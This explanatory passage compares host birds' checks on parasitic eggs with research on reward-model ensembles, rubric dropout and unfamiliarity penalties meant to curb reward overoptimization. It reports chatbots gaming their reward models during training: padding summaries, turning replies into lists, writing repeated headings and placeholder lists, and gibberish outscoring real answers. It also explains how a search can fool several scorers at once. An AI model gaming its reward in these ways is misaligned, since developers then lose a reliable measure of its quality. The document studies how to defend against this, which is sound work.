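If the scores for each cue are added up, the giant egg wins on size alone. Using the lowest score instead prevents that, but an egg that exaggerates every cue, as the plaster egg with polka dots did, still beats the real one. Of the three rules, only using the lowest match score puts the bird's own egg first, because a match score falls when a feature is too strong as well as when it is too weak.

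### Hosts that compare eggs with their own

Host birds often use several features to recognize a parasite's egg. Dainson (2017) lists shape, colour, pattern and size as the typical visual cues, and cites Spottiswoode and Stevens (2010) among the evidence. Spottiswoode and Stevens work in Zambia on the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in the nests of small birds such as prinias.

The eggs of these hosts vary widely in colour and pattern, and so do the cuckoo finch's. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* reports that the cuckoo finch lays without regard to which type of egg a host has, and that hosts reject many of its eggs. A prinia's standard therefore differs from the gull's, in that an egg bluer than her own is a worse match.

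Even a sum can work like a conjunctive rule if it adds up mismatches. Let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be an egg's differences from the host's own in colour, pattern and size, and suppose that the host's acceptance is

$$e^{-(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2+\Delta_3^2)} = e^{-\Delta_1^2}\cdot e^{-\Delta_2^2}\cdot e^{-\Delta_3^2}$$

An egg that matches perfectly in pattern and size but is 3 units off in colour has an acceptance of 0.0001, and no change in its size can make up for the difference in colour. The formula is the same as in a radial-basis network, with the host's own egg as the stored example.

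Testing whether prinias follow such a rule is harder than testing whether they use several cues. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* describes rejection tests in which researchers swap one of a prinia's eggs for another prinia's and measure how the two eggs differ in volume, shape, pattern and colour. Natural eggs can differ in all of these at once, so dummy eggs that differ in only one would show more directly whether prinias accept an egg with a single mismatch when its other features match well.

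### Five reward models instead of one

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five scores: their average, the lowest of them, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

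The penalty relies on the signal that Adv-RM uses to find bad answers, but here it lowers their scores during training. With invented scores and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the three rules give:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

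With averaging, one faulty model can determine the result. The other two rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with openly available models. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the preference labels, because human judges disagree about a quarter of the time. The five reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, quality never declined when they used the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. It did decline when they averaged the scores of models trained on the reversed labels.

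In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it unless the team added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the chatbot's final quality. The average evidently did worse than the cautious rules because training on it led the chatbot to answers that only some of the models overrated. With reversed labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot trained on the average, but only by about 20% when it trained with the penalty for disagreement.

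Five reward models also take more memory and computing time than one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this as a reason to seek a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. Coste and colleagues consider the extra demand modest, because developers can make all five from one pretrained model. But starting from the same pretrained model makes the five more alike.

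### Mistakes that all five make

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

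The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they differed much more when a search chose the answers. Two reward models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

The table shows how often the best-of-n answer beat one from the original chatbot, according to a larger reward model. It covers the largest of the three sizes.

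| Scores used to pick the answer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with the same pretraining, lowest | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five with different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five with different pretraining, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Here the average did better than the lowest score, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found with reversed labels. The lowest score did slightly better only for summaries with smaller reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that small models' scores vary more, so guarding against one bad score helps more. Coste and colleagues also searched through far more answers, which makes it more likely that a single faulty model's score will determine which answer is chosen.

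Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles did not stop chatbots from finding flaws that most or all of the reward models shared. Three cases are especially clear:

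- When the team trained a chatbot to write helpful replies, about half its replies became lists with three of the five reward models, and also with the ensemble. Only about 8% of the replies in the human comparisons were lists, and judges preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
- Summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
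- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. The ensembles brought little improvement, probably because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy.

The long summaries are to be expected if a reward model extends a small difference in its training comparisons far beyond their range, as with the three-cell tail. Every model trained on those comparisons is exposed to the same difference. The preference for lists looks more like a hidden one, since the comparisons did not favour lists, but it appeared in several separately pretrained models.

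A simple calculation shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose each model's error is a shared part with variance $s^2$ plus an individual part with variance $u^2$. The error of the average of $k$ models then has variance

$$s^2 + \frac{u^2}{k}$$

If the shared and independent errors each have a variance of 1, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 1. A search for high scores will then favour answers whose scores the shared error raises.

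### A different checklist at every step

A checklist seems to offer many cues at once. In the experiments reported in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), each medical prompt came with an average of about 30 criteria, such as "well-organized" or a specific fact that the answer should include. A cheap AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, the researchers gave the model new medical questions and had both this judge and a stronger, more expensive one grade its answers.

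For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The weighted share is a sum, so an answer can make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the same remaining criteria apply to all 16, so their scores are still comparable.

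Dropping criteria at random makes some advantages less dependable than others, but it doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria, each with a 50% chance of being used. One answer beats the group average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on all ten. Both have an average advantage of 0.5. The first answer's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5, because it is either 1 or 0, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.16. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though they treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

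The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, by the share of criteria dropped.

| Model size | Medical: none | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

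Dropout mostly slowed the decline and hardly changed peak scores. On science questions, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. On medical questions, stopping at step 240 would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs the expensive judge to know when to stop.

Most of these figures each come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, the score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout, so small gains from a single run may not be reliable. The science results are more convincing because the gains are larger and appear at every model size.

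Dropping too many criteria lowers performance. With 60% of them removed, the largest model's medical score was 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 it reached with the full checklist, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

Near-duplicate criteria are another weakness. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. The team therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a whole. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8 is again from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, where an earlier comparison had gone in the opposite direction.

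The same weaker judge also scores all the criteria. When it disagreed with the stronger judge, it had nearly always accepted something the stronger judge rejected. Text that benefits from this leniency could therefore raise the score on many criteria at once, and dropping some criteria at random would not remove that advantage.

### Marking down the unfamiliar

Familiarity can serve as a separate cue. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reversed a technique that rewards game-playing programs for exploring unfamiliar situations. Their method, "caution", penalizes unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical chatbot answers. Its predictions are good for answers like those and tend to be worse for others, so the error measures unfamiliarity:

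$$R_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's actual internal activity and $P$ is the small network's prediction.

They tested this by having a small Llama chatbot generate up to 512 answers to each question and choosing the best one. Each question had a known correct answer. The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512 and, for comparison, the reward model's best result at any number of answers.

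| Questions | Reward model, best result | Reward model at 512 | Penalty alone at 512 | Both at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Combining the reward model with the penalty worked best on GSM8K and nearly removed the decline. On the harder sets, the combination did worse than the penalty alone, and worse than the reward model had done when choosing from fewer answers. A second cue doesn't help much if the first is bad enough to make the combined score favor worse answers.

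In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it lacked the required format for the final answer. A short, correct answer in the right format went from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers in the expected format, which would matter less for an essay or a piece of advice.

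The method needs two extra network passes for each answer, but these can run in parallel, and training the small network requires no human labels. The small network's predictions also have to be imperfect. Larger versions predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but led to worse choices of answer, apparently because they predicted that activity too well even for unfamiliar answers.

Many animals are similarly wary of unfamiliar food and objects, a trait biologists call neophobia. A rat that avoids a strange food is less likely to poison itself but may miss a good meal. A cautious reward model may likewise reject an unusual answer that is better than the typical ones. Animals can lose their wariness when a new food proves harmless, but the small network can't learn from results in this way because its training ends before it is used to judge answers.

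Wariness also does not protect every animal from supernormal stimuli, since gull chicks still peck at the red rod. Caution can fail in a similar way, because the penalty is subtracted from the reward and a high enough reward can outweigh it. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average, so reversing that ranking would take a penalty more than 26 points larger than the penalty on GPT-5's answers.

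### Fooling every scorer at once

Taking the lowest score avoids the weakness of a sum, but a free enough search can raise every score together. Suppose $k$ scorers each use a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights of the same overall size, and that raising one score by a given amount takes a change of length $t$. If any two sets of weights have a correlation of $\rho$, raising all $k$ scores by that amount takes a change of length

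$$t\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Fooling five unrelated scorers at once takes 2.2 times the change needed to fool one, or 1.3 times if the correlation between them is 0.5. An attacker who can alter 150,528 pixel values may be able to make a change that large and still keep it invisible. These figures assume that each scorer is a weighted sum, which real networks are not, but Elsayed and colleagues did alter photographs to fool ten networks at once.

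Several cues offer more protection when the searcher can't change everything. A chatbot choosing among its own fluent answers may not have one that exploits five reward models at once. A cuckoo finch is even more restricted, because she doesn't match her egg to the nest she lays it in. If all prinias laid identical eggs, natural selection could gradually improve the cuckoo finch's match in colour, pattern and size together, and checking all three would protect the prinias less and less.
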